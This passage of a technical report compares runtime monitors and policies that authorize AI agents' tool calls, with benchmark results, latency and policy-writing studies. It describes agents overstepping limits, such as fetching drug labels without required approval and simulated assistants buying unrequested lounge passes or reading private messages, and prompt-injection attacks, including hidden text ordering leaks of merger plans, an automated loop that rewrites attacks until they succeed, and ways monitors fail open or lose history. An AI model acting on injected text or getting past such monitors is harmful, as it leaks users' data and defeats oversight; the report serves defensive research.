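Both scores are useful because completed calls measure the damage and attempts show how often the attacker gained control of the model. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests a defense that shows the model untrusted text as images, reports a similar pair of scores. Its strict score counts only attacks that achieve the attacker's goal with the right arguments, and its relaxed score also counts malformed attempts.

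### The same rule in a prompt and in a monitor

In a small test, Palumbo and colleagues compared writing a company's rules into the agent's prompt with enforcing them through a monitor, FORGE. A GPT-4.1-mini agent had to summarize a document and email the result. Hidden text in the document posed as a mandatory compliance audit, approved by the head of security, and told the agent to send top-secret merger plans to an outside address. With a prompt forbidding such leaks, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With FORGE, it never sent them, whether the policy used fixed clearances or tracked untrusted and secret data. The agent completed the harmless version of the task every time. The test shows that a prompt can fail completely, but five trials of one attack are too few to estimate how often prompts fail.

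A larger test used τ²-bench, which, like τ-bench, consists of customer-service conversations without attacks. A second model plays the customer, and the benchmark measures whether agents follow business rules. Three newer models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) attempted each of 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks four times. Both versions of the agent had the full rules in the prompt, and one also had FORGE enforcing them.

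| Setting | Success, prompt only | Success, prompt and FORGE | All four tries succeed, prompt only | All four tries succeed, prompt and FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 74.7% | 81.5% | 58.0% | 67.3% |
| Retail | 86.3% | 87.4% | 71.9% | 74.6% |

The rules use the user's request, the arguments and the history together. An agent can't add checked bags to a booking unless the customer asked for them. It can't cancel a reservation that it hasn't looked up. A refund must go to the original payment method or to a gift card in the customer's profile, so the monitor has to compare the refund's arguments with an earlier result.

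FORGE refused 246 calls in 199 trials, and the agent still completed the task in 160 of those trials (80%), a far better recovery rate than on AgentDojo. The models here are newer, and a refusal usually names something the agent can get, such as confirmation from the customer, who is there to give it.

The airline gain comes from only 33 of the 150 combinations of airline task and model, those in which FORGE refused a call. Success in those rose from 38.6% to 69.7%, while average success in the rest didn't change. Results for individual models still varied. In the airline tasks where FORGE refused no calls, GPT-5.2's rate of four successes in a row rose by 12.9 points and Gemini's fell by 8.3. Chance alone seems to produce differences of that size, so the retail gain of about one point is weak evidence of a real effect.

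The scores also miss violations because τ²-bench mainly checks whether the shop's database ends in the right state. Palumbo and colleagues found 17 retail trials run without FORGE in which the agent looked up products before the customer had logged in, and 13 of those still received full marks. FORGE's airline rules also leave a gap because they accept a confirmation from anywhere in the customer's messages without tying it to a reservation, so a "yes" to one booking could count for another.

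### Approval for a drug database

The drug-safety test used MALADE, a system of five agents that looks for links between types of drug and health outcomes. One of its questions is whether beta blockers reduce deaths after a heart attack. One agent retrieves drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The policy allows this only if the user has the right role and the agent has obtained a supervisor's approval during its current session.

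Without FORGE, the agent fetched labels without approval 40 times across 15 trials, at least once in every trial. With FORGE, the agent made 40 such attempts and the monitor blocked all of them. Each time, the agent read the refusal, called the approval tool and tried again. All 15 answers were correct both with and without the monitor.

A rule based on the caller and the tool name would have allowed all 40 accesses, because querying the database was this agent's job. The monitor needed a record of approvals. It also needed to record which session each approval belonged to, because the agent started a new session whenever another agent gave it work.

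The result is weaker evidence about oversight. The refusal message told the agent to call the approval tool repeatedly until it received authorization, and an approval gained by asking again doesn't show that anyone judged the request. The labels are also public, so no secret was at risk. The experiment shows that a monitor can enforce an order of steps, which a prompt did not achieve in a single trial.

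### SARA with parts removed

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* reports tests of SARA, the monitor that separates evidence from authority, including tests that removed its inputs one at a time to show the effect of each. The tests used AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark of shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks that depend more on information the agent finds while it works. The table gives the results with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

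| Defense | AgentDojo utility | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDyn utility | AgentDyn attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 15.79% | 65.0% | 16.07% |
| Tool filter | 66.7% | 2.01% | 44.2% | 1.83% |
| CaMeL | 40.9% | 0.11% | 25.3% | 0.12% |
| SARA | 66.7% | 0.06% | 56.0% | 0.17% |

Utility is the share of tasks completed when there is no attack. The tool filter matched SARA's utility on AgentDojo but fell 12 points behind on AgentDyn, as expected from a defense that chooses its tools early. CaMeL, which writes its whole plan in advance, lost the most utility, but the loss depends heavily on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, CaMeL completed 71.7% of AgentDojo tasks and the tool filter completed 39.5%.

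The next table shows what happened when the researchers removed parts of SARA.

| Version | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDojo utility under attack | AgentDyn attack success | AgentDyn utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SARA | 0.06% | 63.4% | 0.17% | 54.9% |
| No record of actions proposed by outside text | 3.37% | 62.1% | 3.02% | 53.2% |
| No veto on unsupported arguments | 2.49% | 64.5% | 2.73% | 56.5% |
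| No-History-Promotion rule removed | 0.65% | 64.8% | 0.75% | 54.6% |
| No history of successful calls | 0.00% | 53.5% | 0.12% | 42.1% |

On AgentDojo, the full system let through two of 3,528 attacks. The system let through 119 without the record of what outside text had proposed, and 88 without the veto on arguments. The veto protects against calls that fit the task but have the wrong recipient or target, which the checks on the goal and the chain of steps can't catch. The system let through 23 without the No-History-Promotion rule, which stops a suspicious value from gaining support by reappearing in a later result.

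History had the opposite role. Without it, attacks succeeded slightly less often, but the agent's task completion rate under attack fell by about 10 points on AgentDojo and 13 on AgentDyn. SARA rejected legitimate calls because it had no history to support values such as file names. History mostly gives SARA's monitor reasons to approve calls, whereas in Ana's session it gives the monitor a reason to refuse the second payment.

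The 3.37% figure probably understates how much SARA relies on detecting proposed actions. In that test, SARA ran without detection but still reviewed every call with side effects. In normal use, an attack that got past the Action Probe wouldn't trigger those reviews.

SARA also worked less well with agents that recover poorly from a refusal. On AgentDyn, Llama 3.3 70B completed 51.5% of attack-free tasks without SARA and 38.3% with it, although attack success fell from 18.3% to 0.1%.

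### Models that resist or simply fail

The attack success rates above also depend on how easily GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two older models, are fooled. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel settings. With no defense, the benchmark's standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, so a policy could barely improve on that. DRIFT's generated policies still cut Haiku's utility from 70.2% to 45.6%.

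A low attack success rate doesn't always mean that the model recognized the attack. *Render Before Reading* also recorded no successful attacks on Haiku under its default prompt, but in the logs, the model often put off financial actions when the request left out details. The researchers then used a prompt that told it to act without asking for clarification. In *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded only 4.0% of the time with no defense, largely because 19% to 35% of the model's tool calls failed.

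Attack success rates without a defense can differ widely between papers, even for the same model and benchmark. For an undefended GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* gives a rate of 15.8%, while the breakdown by Ma and colleagues comes to 58.6%. The first figure averages four wordings of the attack over all four settings, and the second uses one strong wording and leaves out the office workspace. A claim that a defense "cuts attacks to 2%" therefore means little without the undefended rate from the same test. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) also found that behavior varied substantially across the 13 models it ran through AgentDojo.

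### Attacks that adapt

The standard attacks use fixed text, but a real attacker can keep rewording an attack. AutoDojo does this automatically, using a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rewrite the hidden text for a given agent and defense.

1. The system tests a set of known attacks and ranks them by success.
2. The rewriting model sees the five best attempts with their scores, and suggests why each worked or failed.
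3. It writes one new text.
4. The system plants the text where the agent will read it, and adds the result to the ranking.

It repeats the last three steps six times. One text has to work for many users, so its score is the number of user requests *c*, out of a set *C*, for which the agent carries out the attacker's goal:

*S*(*x*) = Σ_{*c* ∈ *C*} 1[the attack succeeds in *c* with text *x*]

The attacker sees only this count, not the model's weights or which defense is running. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard, ProtectAI and DataFilter represent defenses that scan or clean incoming text instead of authorizing calls.

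| Defense | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% |

The text filters did worst, since an attacker can reword a sentence until it stops looking like an instruction. Policies on tool calls did better because they don't depend on how the attack is worded. ROPE, for example, requires sensitive arguments to trace back to the user. CaMeL, which isn't in the table, let through no attack of either kind in banking or Slack with any of the five models. A few attacks succeeded in travel, the setting that includes the hotel recommendation.

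An adapted attack sometimes scores lower than the fixed one because AutoDojo requires its final text to differ from every text it started with. A real attacker would use whichever worked better, so the higher number in each row is more realistic. A stronger attacker could exceed even that number. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers with access to the model's weights and full knowledge of the defense reached attack success rates above 90% against many published defenses.

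How much the user's request leaves unspecified also matters. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks into three groups and measured how well the fixed attack worked against GPT-4o-mini with no defense.

| What the request leaves open | Example | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Change my address to the one given here | 43.3% |
| Some arguments | Pay the bill in this file | 63.9% |
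| The action itself | Do everything on my online to-do list | 87.5% |

Ana's request to pay Bolt's invoice belongs in the middle row. The last row has only 24 of the 389 cases, but much of what people want from an assistant resembles them. The policies on calls mostly closed this gap. One exception was Progent with DeepSeek-v4-Flash, against which adapted attacks succeeded in five of the 24 cases.

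Defenses lowered the agent's completion rate on a set of attack-free AgentDyn tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 46.7% of them with no defense, 43.3% with ROPE, 18.3% with DRIFT and 6.7% with Progent. A policy drafted from the user's request tends to forbid steps that the request doesn't determine.

*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tests how security depends on who chooses the policy. Its system enforces a policy while a diffusion language model generates output. With a policy fixed before the attack, no adapted attack succeeded. When a language model selected the policy, attacks succeeded in about 10% of banking scenarios and in none of the other three settings. A fixed policy still lets an attacker steer the agent among the actions it permits.

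Neither FORGE nor SARA has comparable results against adapted attacks. FORGE's rules on destinations should be hard to bypass with persuasive text, because they don't rely on a model's judgment. SARA is more exposed, since its Probe is a model that reads the attacker's text.

### Policies written by the people testing them

Palumbo and colleagues wrote FORGE's provenance policy for AgentDojo and then tested it on the same benchmark. Some of its rules fit the benchmark closely, such as the one about deleting the largest file, which matches a user task. A company's own tasks will include selections that nobody has written a rule for, such as the cheapest supplier or the oldest unpaid invoice. The company's policy would probably start out blocking more legitimate work than 62.5% utility suggests, or allowing more than 0.9% of attacks.

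AutoDojo has a related weakness because Ma is also the lead author of ROPE, which did well in AutoDojo's tests. SARA's developers likewise ran all the rival defenses in their own comparison. They followed the official implementations, but people usually know how to get the best results from a system they built.

Progent did much worse when another group tested it. Its developers reported a 1.0% attack success rate on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and no loss of utility. Ma and colleagues measured about 8% with GPT-4o-mini and a utility loss of up to seven points. The weaker model and two hotel attacks that Progent's developers had excluded explain part of the difference.

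## Latency and stored state

Policies that use more information take longer to decide and need more records between calls. Over a session, the added time is roughly

*delay* = *n* × (*e* + *g*) + *r* × *m*

where *n* is the number of calls, *e* the time to evaluate the rules for one call, *g* the time to gather the information they use, *r* the number of refusals, and *m* the time the model spends responding to each refusal. In published tests, *e* and *g* together come to a few milliseconds, unless a language model makes the decision. Since *m* is usually several seconds, refusals slow an agent far more than rules do.

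### Evaluating rules and gathering information

Uppala's proxy, which hides forbidden tools, shows the difference between *e* and *g*. It took a median of 1.52 ms to answer a request for the tool list. The database query for the permitted tools took 1.39 ms, and comparing the role with the tools' tags took about 0.05 ms. The agent's software waited 2.78 ms in all. Everything ran on one machine, so a registry on another server would add network time to each request. These figures are for listing tools. The proxy also consults the registry when a call arrives, so that check probably takes about as long.

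Palumbo and colleagues timed FORGE while 32 agents worked on τ²-bench's airline tasks at once. The median decision took 0.19 ms at the monitor, including any wait for up-to-date records, and 0.72 ms as measured in the agent's software. Most of the difference comes from the agent's Python code and from sending the request. In a separate test, they replayed 998 recorded requests repeatedly, and the monitor made about 24,000 decisions a second. The replay used finished event graphs, so a live system, which must also update them, would make fewer decisions a second.

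Chinaei designed the monitor ARM to record refusals as well as successful calls. It ran all its checks in a median of under 1 ms on a desktop-class Apple chip, in test sessions with tens of tool calls and hundreds of data items. Chinaei warns against extrapolating to much longer histories, because the time to search the graph grows with its size.

### What a refusal costs

FORGE's checks take less than a millisecond, but agents on AgentDojo took noticeably longer to finish with FORGE running. The table gives the mean over 5,230 runs of each configuration, all of which repeated the user's request after tool results.

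| Configuration | Mean run time | Runs with at least one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No runtime defense | 5.93 s | None |
| Tool filter | 6.40 s | Not applicable |
| Provenance of each argument | 7.70 s | 1,726 (33%) |
| One label for the conversation | 10.18 s | 3,032 (58%) |

The provenance policy added 1.77 s to the average run. Twenty checks at 0.72 ms each would take 0.014 s, so the checks explain almost none of the increase. Palumbo and colleagues attribute part of the extra time to the model's additional turns after a blocked call. If all the added time came from runs with a refusal, those runs took about 5.4 s longer on average, an increase nearly as long as an undefended run.

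Under the provenance policy, the median run time rose by only about 6%, while the mean rose by 30%. The median rose less because two-thirds of the runs had no refusal and took about as long as before. The remaining third took longer, which raised the mean. Most of Ana's sessions would take about the same time as before, and some would take about twice as long. With one label for the conversation, more than half the runs had a refusal, so the median probably rose much more.

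These delays would persist even if nobody attacked the agent, because most of the refusals seem to come from the ordinary work of the task. The provenance policy refused at least one call in 31% of the attack-free runs and 33% of the attacked ones. For the conversation label, the figures were 59% and 58%.

In 15 trials of MALADE, the drug-safety system, FORGE blocked 40 calls, and the mean trial time rose from 59.4 s to 67.3 s. Each refusal added roughly 3 s, including the request for approval and the second attempt. The cost of model use rose from 5.9 to 7.1 cents per trial.

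Refusals were rarer on τ²-bench, where mean trial time rose from 67.1 s to 70.7 s for airline tasks and fell from 63.8 s to 63.6 s for retail tasks. The fall in retail shows that some of these differences are due to chance.

A policy that wrongly refuses one call in 20, at 3 s per refusal, adds an average of 150 ms per call, about 200 times as long as FORGE's check takes. A slower rule that makes fewer mistakes would usually save time. On AgentDojo, the provenance policy has many more rules than the conversation label, yet its runs were 2.5 s shorter on average.

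### Model judges

Language models are much slower than written rules. On 200 AgentDojo runs with Qwen3-max, *ToolFence* reports a mean run time of 10.3 s, compared with 6.31 s without a defense. CaMeL took 81.7 s because it repeatedly calls a model to write and revise its program. ToolFence's developers ran both systems, and CaMeL's developers might have found a faster setup.

The tests on Agent Security Bench show how much of the delay comes from the judge. The published run times are multiples of the undefended agent's run time.

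| Version | Judge calls per task | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| Judge on every call | 2.8 | 3.6× |
| No reuse of earlier approvals | 1.8 | 2.4× |
| No automatic approval of harmless reads | 1.6 | 2.2× |
| Full ToolFence | 0.9 | 1.8× |
| No new permissions during the task | 0 | 1.5× |

The last version never calls the judge but still takes about 1.5 times as long as running with no defense, presumably because a model drafts the permissions before the agent starts.

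The table allows two estimates of the time per judgement, measured in lengths of an undefended run. Judging every call added 2.6 run lengths for 2.8 judgements, or about 0.93 each. Full ToolFence made 0.9 judgements and took 0.3 run lengths longer than the version without a judge, or about 0.33 per judgement. If an undefended run takes 6.31 s, as on AgentDojo, a judgement takes between 2 and 6 s. This range shows only the order of magnitude because the two benchmarks used different agent models and tasks.

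### A session of 100 calls

The next table multiplies each figure by 100 calls.

| Check | Time per call | Total for 100 calls |
|---|---|---|
| FORGE, at the monitor | 0.19 ms | 0.02 s |
| FORGE, measured in the agent's software | 0.72 ms | 0.07 s |
| ARM | Under 1 ms | Under 0.1 s |
| Uppala's proxy, measured in the agent's software | 2.78 ms | 0.28 s |
| Judge on every call | 2 to 6 s | 3.5 to 10 minutes |
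| Judge on 32% of calls, as in full ToolFence | 2 to 6 s when used | 1 to 3 minutes |

Totals calculated from medians are slightly low, because a few slow calls raise the mean. But even if every request to the proxy took as long as the slowest 1%, about 6 ms, the total would be only 0.6 s. The ARM figure is an extrapolation, since Chinaei's sessions were shorter than the one assumed here. The systems ran on different machines with different workloads, so the first four rows don't show which design is fastest.

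Ten refusals at 3 s each would add 30 s, more than all the rule-based checks in the table combined. Any time Ana takes to answer an approval request would add to this.

### Cheap checks first

The usual way to reduce the delay is to run fast checks on every call and slow ones only where they matter. If the rules take time *c*₁ and pass a share *s* of calls to a judge that takes *c*₂, the average time per call is

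*c*₁ + *s* × *c*₂

In the ToolFence tests, *s* was about 0.32 (0.9 judge calls per task instead of 2.8). Since *c*₁ is negligible, the company saves about two-thirds of the judging time.

For Ana's company, the order could be:

1. Check the caller, the tool's name and the arguments against written rules.
2. Check the session's history and the provenance of sensitive arguments.
3. Send calls that no rule settles to a judge.
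4. Ask Ana about payments and about emails to new recipients.

Stopping early is safe when a fast check denies the call. ARM, for example, has four layers of checks, and a denial from any of them is final. Stopping early to allow a call is riskier, because the later checks never examine it.

ToolFence therefore skips the judge only when the tool reads local data without changing anything, the judge has approved this kind of read before, and every argument comes from the user's request. A request to a web address that the agent found on a page still goes to the judge, because it could send data to whoever controls the address. ToolFence also limits how many reads can skip the judge.

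The monitor has to log even harmless reads. If it allowed the assistant to read the contract without logging the read, the log would contain no confidential read, and the history rule would later allow call B.

### What the monitor has to store

Each kind of information needs different records.

| Information | What the system stores | For how long | Who should write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller and tool name | Roles, signing keys and the list of tools | Until an administrator changes them | Administrators and the login service |
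| Arguments | Rules, limits and registers such as the supplier list | Until someone corrects them | Administrators and finance staff |
| User's request | Ana's words and the permissions drafted from them | Until the task ends | The host, after checking any expansion |
| Execution history | Calls, results, approvals, refusals and reserved money | The session, or longer for payments | The monitor, with approvals from the host |
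| Provenance | Labels or an event graph | As long as anything derived from the data is in use | Trusted code around the model and the tools |
| Effects | Each tool's class, contract and version | Until the tool changes | Administrators who have reviewed the tool |

The last column never lists the assistant, because a hijacked agent could otherwise supply the evidence for its own calls. ARM also makes later edits to its log detectable by including in each entry a fingerprint of the previous one. If somebody alters an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next entry. This doesn't prevent edits, and it doesn't reveal that the newest entries are missing unless another system has a copy of the last fingerprint.

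The next table shows what can go wrong with each record.

| Information | If the record is lost | If it is out of date | If several agents share the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller and tool name | Calls stop because the monitor can't confirm who is making them | A former employee's token works until it expires | The last agent in a chain may have a wider role than Ana |
| Arguments | A rule that needs the supplier register denies every payment | A fraudulent account still passes | Agents may check different copies of the register |
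| User's request | Calls that only the request justifies fail | Permissions from a finished task remain available | A second agent gets the assistant's wording of the task |
| Execution history | Approvals disappear, and so do payment counts | A payment still in progress is missing, so its repeat passes | Each agent can spend the full allowance |
| Provenance | Untrusted text looks trusted | The monitor decides before a label arrives | A message between agents may arrive without its label |
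| Effects | A cautious default blocks the tool | A changed tool keeps its old class | One agent saves the contract to a shared file and another sends the file |

Surapani and colleagues identify aggregation bounds, which limit what separate calls may add up to, as one of the two main unresolved gaps in agent authorization. A shared record can address split allowances, but every agent must then check it before each payment, and payments stop when it is unavailable.

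### When history disappears

Losing part of the history can make a policy stricter or looser. If a rule permits a call only when some earlier event matches, losing records can make it block more calls but never fewer. If a rule forbids a call when some earlier event matches, losing records can make it let more calls through but never fewer.

In AgentCore's share sale example, losing the approval blocks the sale, but in Ana's session, losing the record of call C would let call D through. A company can avoid the second problem by storing what the agent may still do instead of what it has done. ToolFence stores the remaining uses of each permission, so if that record is lost, the agent has no uses left. If a count of past payments is lost, it restarts at zero and the agent has its full allowance again.

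### AgentCore's limits

AWS sets three quotas for rules written in Dogwood, AgentCore's language for conditions on a session's history. Each policy engine can have at most 25 of these rules, each rule can use at most three temporal operators, and no time window can exceed 24 hours.

The first two quotas allow at most 75 temporal conditions per engine, so a company with 200 suppliers can't give each one its own payment limit this way. It would need general rules that compare the account in the current call with those in earlier calls. Because of the 24-hour limit, a rule against duplicate payments can't catch one made a week later, for example after Bolt sends a reminder, and an approval on Friday afternoon can't support a payment on Monday morning. Limits over longer periods belong in the company's accounts software or at the bank, where the records outlast any session.

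The gateway and all its targets must also be in the same AWS account and region, so a company that runs its finance agents in one account and its sales agents in another can't use these rules to limit their combined spending.

Adding or changing a temporal rule ends the engine's active sessions because, according to AWS, the stored history no longer matches the current rules. The next request in an old session fails with an HTTP 409 conflict error, and the caller has to start a new session with an empty history.

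This could affect Ana even if the change has nothing to do with payments:

1. Call C times out, and the gateway has logged the request.
2. An administrator edits a temporal rule about share sales.
3. The assistant's next request fails with the conflict error.
4. The host opens a new session, and the assistant proposes call D.
5. The rule against repeated payment requests finds none and allows the call.

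Administrators should therefore change temporal rules when no agents have unfinished payments. The host should also either carry unresolved operations into the new session or wait for the bank's answer before opening it. In an emergency, an ordinary `forbid` rule is better, since AWS describes this effect only for temporal rules.

AgentCore also reports the time it spends on temporal rules as a metric, so a company can measure the delay on its own traffic.

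### Keeping copies of the graph current

FORGE records events in one service and authorizes calls in another, so the monitor's copy of the event graph can fall behind. The monitor runs several workers, each with its own copy in memory. Updates are numbered in increasing order, and each worker tracks the latest number it has received.

Suppose the invoice is update 12 and the contract is update 14. The assistant then proposes call B in a message recorded as update 15.

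1. FORGE sends the proposed call to a worker with the number 15 attached.
2. The worker has received updates only up to 13, so it waits.
3. Updates 14 and 15 arrive.
4. The worker applies the rules, finds that the email depends on both untrusted and secret data, and denies it.

Without the wait, the worker would have had information about the invoice but not the contract, and the rule, which needs both, would have allowed the email.

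The graph also grows quickly, because every new message from the model depends on everything the model read. If the host sends the whole conversation each time and the model makes one call per turn, a session with *n* calls has about

*n*² + 2*n*

edges, assuming that it starts with one system message and one user request. That comes to 120 edges for ten calls, 10,200 for 100 and about a million for 1,000, and each worker stores its own copy. Palumbo and colleagues suggest updating the results of the rules as new events arrive, which would help with long sessions, although it has some overhead of its own. ARM's memory use grows only linearly with the length of the session.

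### Caching

A monitor can save time by reusing the verdict from an earlier check, but that would let call D through. It should store only the check's inputs, which is safer but still risky. For example, Uppala's proxy could save about 1.4 ms per request by keeping the list of permitted tools in memory, but a tool that an administrator withdrew at noon would then remain available until the list was refreshed. That saving is not worth the risk when a single model turn takes seconds.

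Reusing a judge's approval saves much more time. ToolFence stores approved permissions without argument values. For example, an entry could record that a payment is allowed if the account and amount come from the user's request. In a later session, a permission of the same form skips the judge, while the monitor still checks the new account and amount. Reuse halved judge calls and left the attack success rate unchanged at 5.1%.

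The benchmark runs don't show what happens after a mistaken approval. If an attacker gets the judge to approve an overly broad permission, later sessions could reuse it without another review. A company that caches permissions should set them to expire and clear them whenever the judge, its instructions or a tool changes.

### When a check can't finish

If the monitor can't reach its database, its judge or another service it needs, it still has to either allow the call (fail open) or deny it (fail closed).

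Failing open gives an attacker a reason to cause the failure. For example, a hidden instruction could make the agent propose hundreds of calls until the judge times out, and then propose a harmful one. Failing closed stops useful work during an outage, and agents that keep retrying add to the load.

ToolFence fails closed when an argument should come from another tool's output and that tool hasn't run. AgentCore rejects a request without a session ID if its engine contains any temporal rule. AWS warns that temporal enforcement fails if the gateway lacks permission to obtain the token that links a session's calls. A company should test what happens to its agents' calls when that permission is missing before it relies on the rules.

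FORGE's wait for updates needs a time limit too. Without one, a worker and the agent could wait indefinitely if the service that records events stops sending them. When the limit expires, the monitor should deny the call, because an incomplete graph may lack a label that would have led to a denial.

During an outage, a company might prefer to deny only payments and outgoing messages and let the agent keep reading files. That works if the judge is unavailable. If the log is unavailable, the reads go unrecorded, so even after the log is back, the monitor won't have the information it needs to stop the agent from emailing a contract it read during the outage.

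## Writing and maintaining the policies

A monitor takes about a millisecond to check a call against a set of rules, but someone has to write those rules and keep them up to date. The amount of work depends on the information the rules use. The table gives the number of entries for Ana's email and payment tools, and for a company with 50 tools. The company's count assumes four arguments per tool and 30 tools that return data.

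| Information | What someone has to write | Ana's two tools | 50 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller and tool name | A row for each tool, for each role | 2 | 50 |
| Arguments | A decision on each argument in the tool's schema (the list of arguments it accepts) | 8 | 200 |
| Execution history | A definition for each kind of log event, and a decision on each pair of tools | 6 events, 1 pair | 150 events, 1,225 pairs |
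| Provenance | A trust label for each source | 4 | 30 or more |
| Effects | Six attributes for each tool | 12 | 300 |

Ana's email tool has six arguments (three recipient fields, the subject, the text and the attachments), and her payment tool has two. Her sources are her request, the invoice, the contract and the supplier register. AgentCore records three kinds of log events for each tool. The number of pairs among *n* tools is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so it grows much faster than the other counts.

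Some of these entries take seconds to write, and many pairs of tools need no rule. Labels can take much longer, because one label per tool is too coarse for an inbox that holds mail from both colleagues and strangers. Using the user's request in the policy adds no rows when a model drafts the rules for each task, as in Progent.

Sorting tools into action types, as Muruaga does, reduces the number of pairs to decide on. With 50 tools in six types, the policy writer assigns each tool a type and decides on 15 pairs of types, which makes 65 decisions instead of 1,225. Adding a 51st tool then takes one more assignment, whereas without types it would add 50 pairs.

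### Letting a model label the tools

A company could also have a language model fill in the entries for effects. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 5. The model read each tool's name, description and schema, and labeled what the tool could do, such as spend, send or delete. Three people independently labeled the same tools. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the instructions, the model's labels matched the people's on the main action for 90% of the tools and on the full set of actions for 69%.

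Yan then simulated a ban on each kind of action. With the model's labels, the ban missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% of the others. Sending the model's uncertain cases to a person cut the missed tools to 11% but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7%. If a company had ten tools that could delete data, a 14% miss rate would leave one or two of them outside a ban on deletion.

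The test set deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the model might do better on an ordinary collection. But when Yan had the model label ten of the difficult tools ten times each, five did not get the same action label every time. A company should therefore have a person check the labels and then store them, instead of asking the model again.

### Rules that ordinary users write

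Researchers have paid little attention to mistakes in policies. In July 2026, Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of coding agents and found that every enforcement mechanism in them assumed a correct policy from a trustworthy author. None of the papers examined what happens when a policy is too broad by mistake, contradicts itself, or grants extra access because its author was short of time. Rashidi's search wasn't exhaustive, so work on these mistakes may exist elsewhere.

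Yan's main experiment, in August 2026, tested rules that ordinary users wrote for themselves. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions, which involved email, a trip to the airport and some follow-up tasks, with no attacker present. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's goals, and the other seven were overreach, things the assistant did that nobody had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

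Yan divided the participants into three groups:

- One group approved or denied every action.
- Another group had an automated reviewer. A model had decided in advance to allow eight actions and send the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant.
- The last group wrote four rules before the day began. Each participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

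Yan expected standing rules to give people stronger control, but the group that wrote rules blocked the least overreach.

| | Approve every action | Automated reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions, including setup | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach prompts that participants approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

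After adjusting for the action and its order, Yan estimated the gap between the rule writers and the people who approved everything at 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with the automated reviewer was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but the time saved was small enough to be due to chance.

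The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant acted. Of their 245 cases of overreach, 199 produced a prompt, and they approved 133 of those. Another 15 ran under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked the other 31. If the rule writers had approved prompts as rarely as the first group did, they would have approved about 80 of the 199 and blocked about 61% of all overreach. Their higher approval rate accounts for the whole gap.

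Yan didn't ask participants why they approved more, but they may have assumed that their rules had already filtered out the worst requests. Participants also approved some actions that they had said before the task the assistant should never take. In 56 cases, a participant had then written an "ask" rule that covered such an action, and when the prompt appeared, they approved 24 of the 56.

Coarse categories explain part of the preference for "ask". A ban on spending would have blocked the airport ride that the participant needed, as well as the lounge pass. But 23 of the 35 participants also chose "ask" for reading private information, even though a ban on that would not have blocked any required action.

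The study used one short simulation with nothing at stake, and Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment. The gap was slightly larger among the people assigned at random, though only 16 of them wrote rules. Company administrators might write better rules than these participants. The results still matter for a rule that asks Ana about every payment, because the protection depends entirely on how she answers. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a company can't rely on its users to notice that their rules are weak.

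### Permission in free text

Rules can also be too strict because the monitor can't find a permission that the user gave. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system where a company deposits money to back promises about its agent's behavior. A user who thinks the agent broke a promise can file a claim, and software checks the log of tool calls against a written rule. The system judges calls only after they run, but a monitor with the same rules would have refused the calls that cause false alarms.

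The October 2026 study used runs from three benchmarks, with some changes to what the agents' software recorded. The rules raised a false alarm in 22 of 298 runs without a violation (7.4%). Hua and colleagues traced 15 of the 22 to permission that the user had given only in free text. In one, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife and typed her address in the request. The rule flagged the email because her address wasn't on its list of recipients, which came from structured records such as contact fields.

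The other seven came from ambiguous policies. One policy required agents to read a file before sharing it outside the company. A user named a file and asked the agent to share it with an outside colleague, and the agent did so without opening it. The rule counted this as a violation, but the models that labeled the runs did not, because the user had already chosen the file. At Ana's company, a policy like "check every invoice before paying it" would be similarly ambiguous, because it could mean opening the invoice, comparing it with the order or calling the supplier.

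Recording permission as data helps with the first problem. Hua and colleagues added a tool to a customer-service benchmark that let the agent ask the user to approve an exact call, and stored the answer in a fixed format. With rules that used these records, the system detected violations in 164 of the 274 runs that contained one, up from 49. However, users have to answer an extra question before each change to the database.

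### Translating written rules

Most companies already have their rules in ordinary documents. A language model can translate these into Datalog, the language FORGE uses, but someone has to check the translation. Suppose Ana's company has this policy:

*The assistant may pay only into accounts on the supplier register. It must not pay the same invoice twice.*

The model might produce this rule:

```
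Deny(x) :- Payment(x), Account(x, v), not Registered(v).
```

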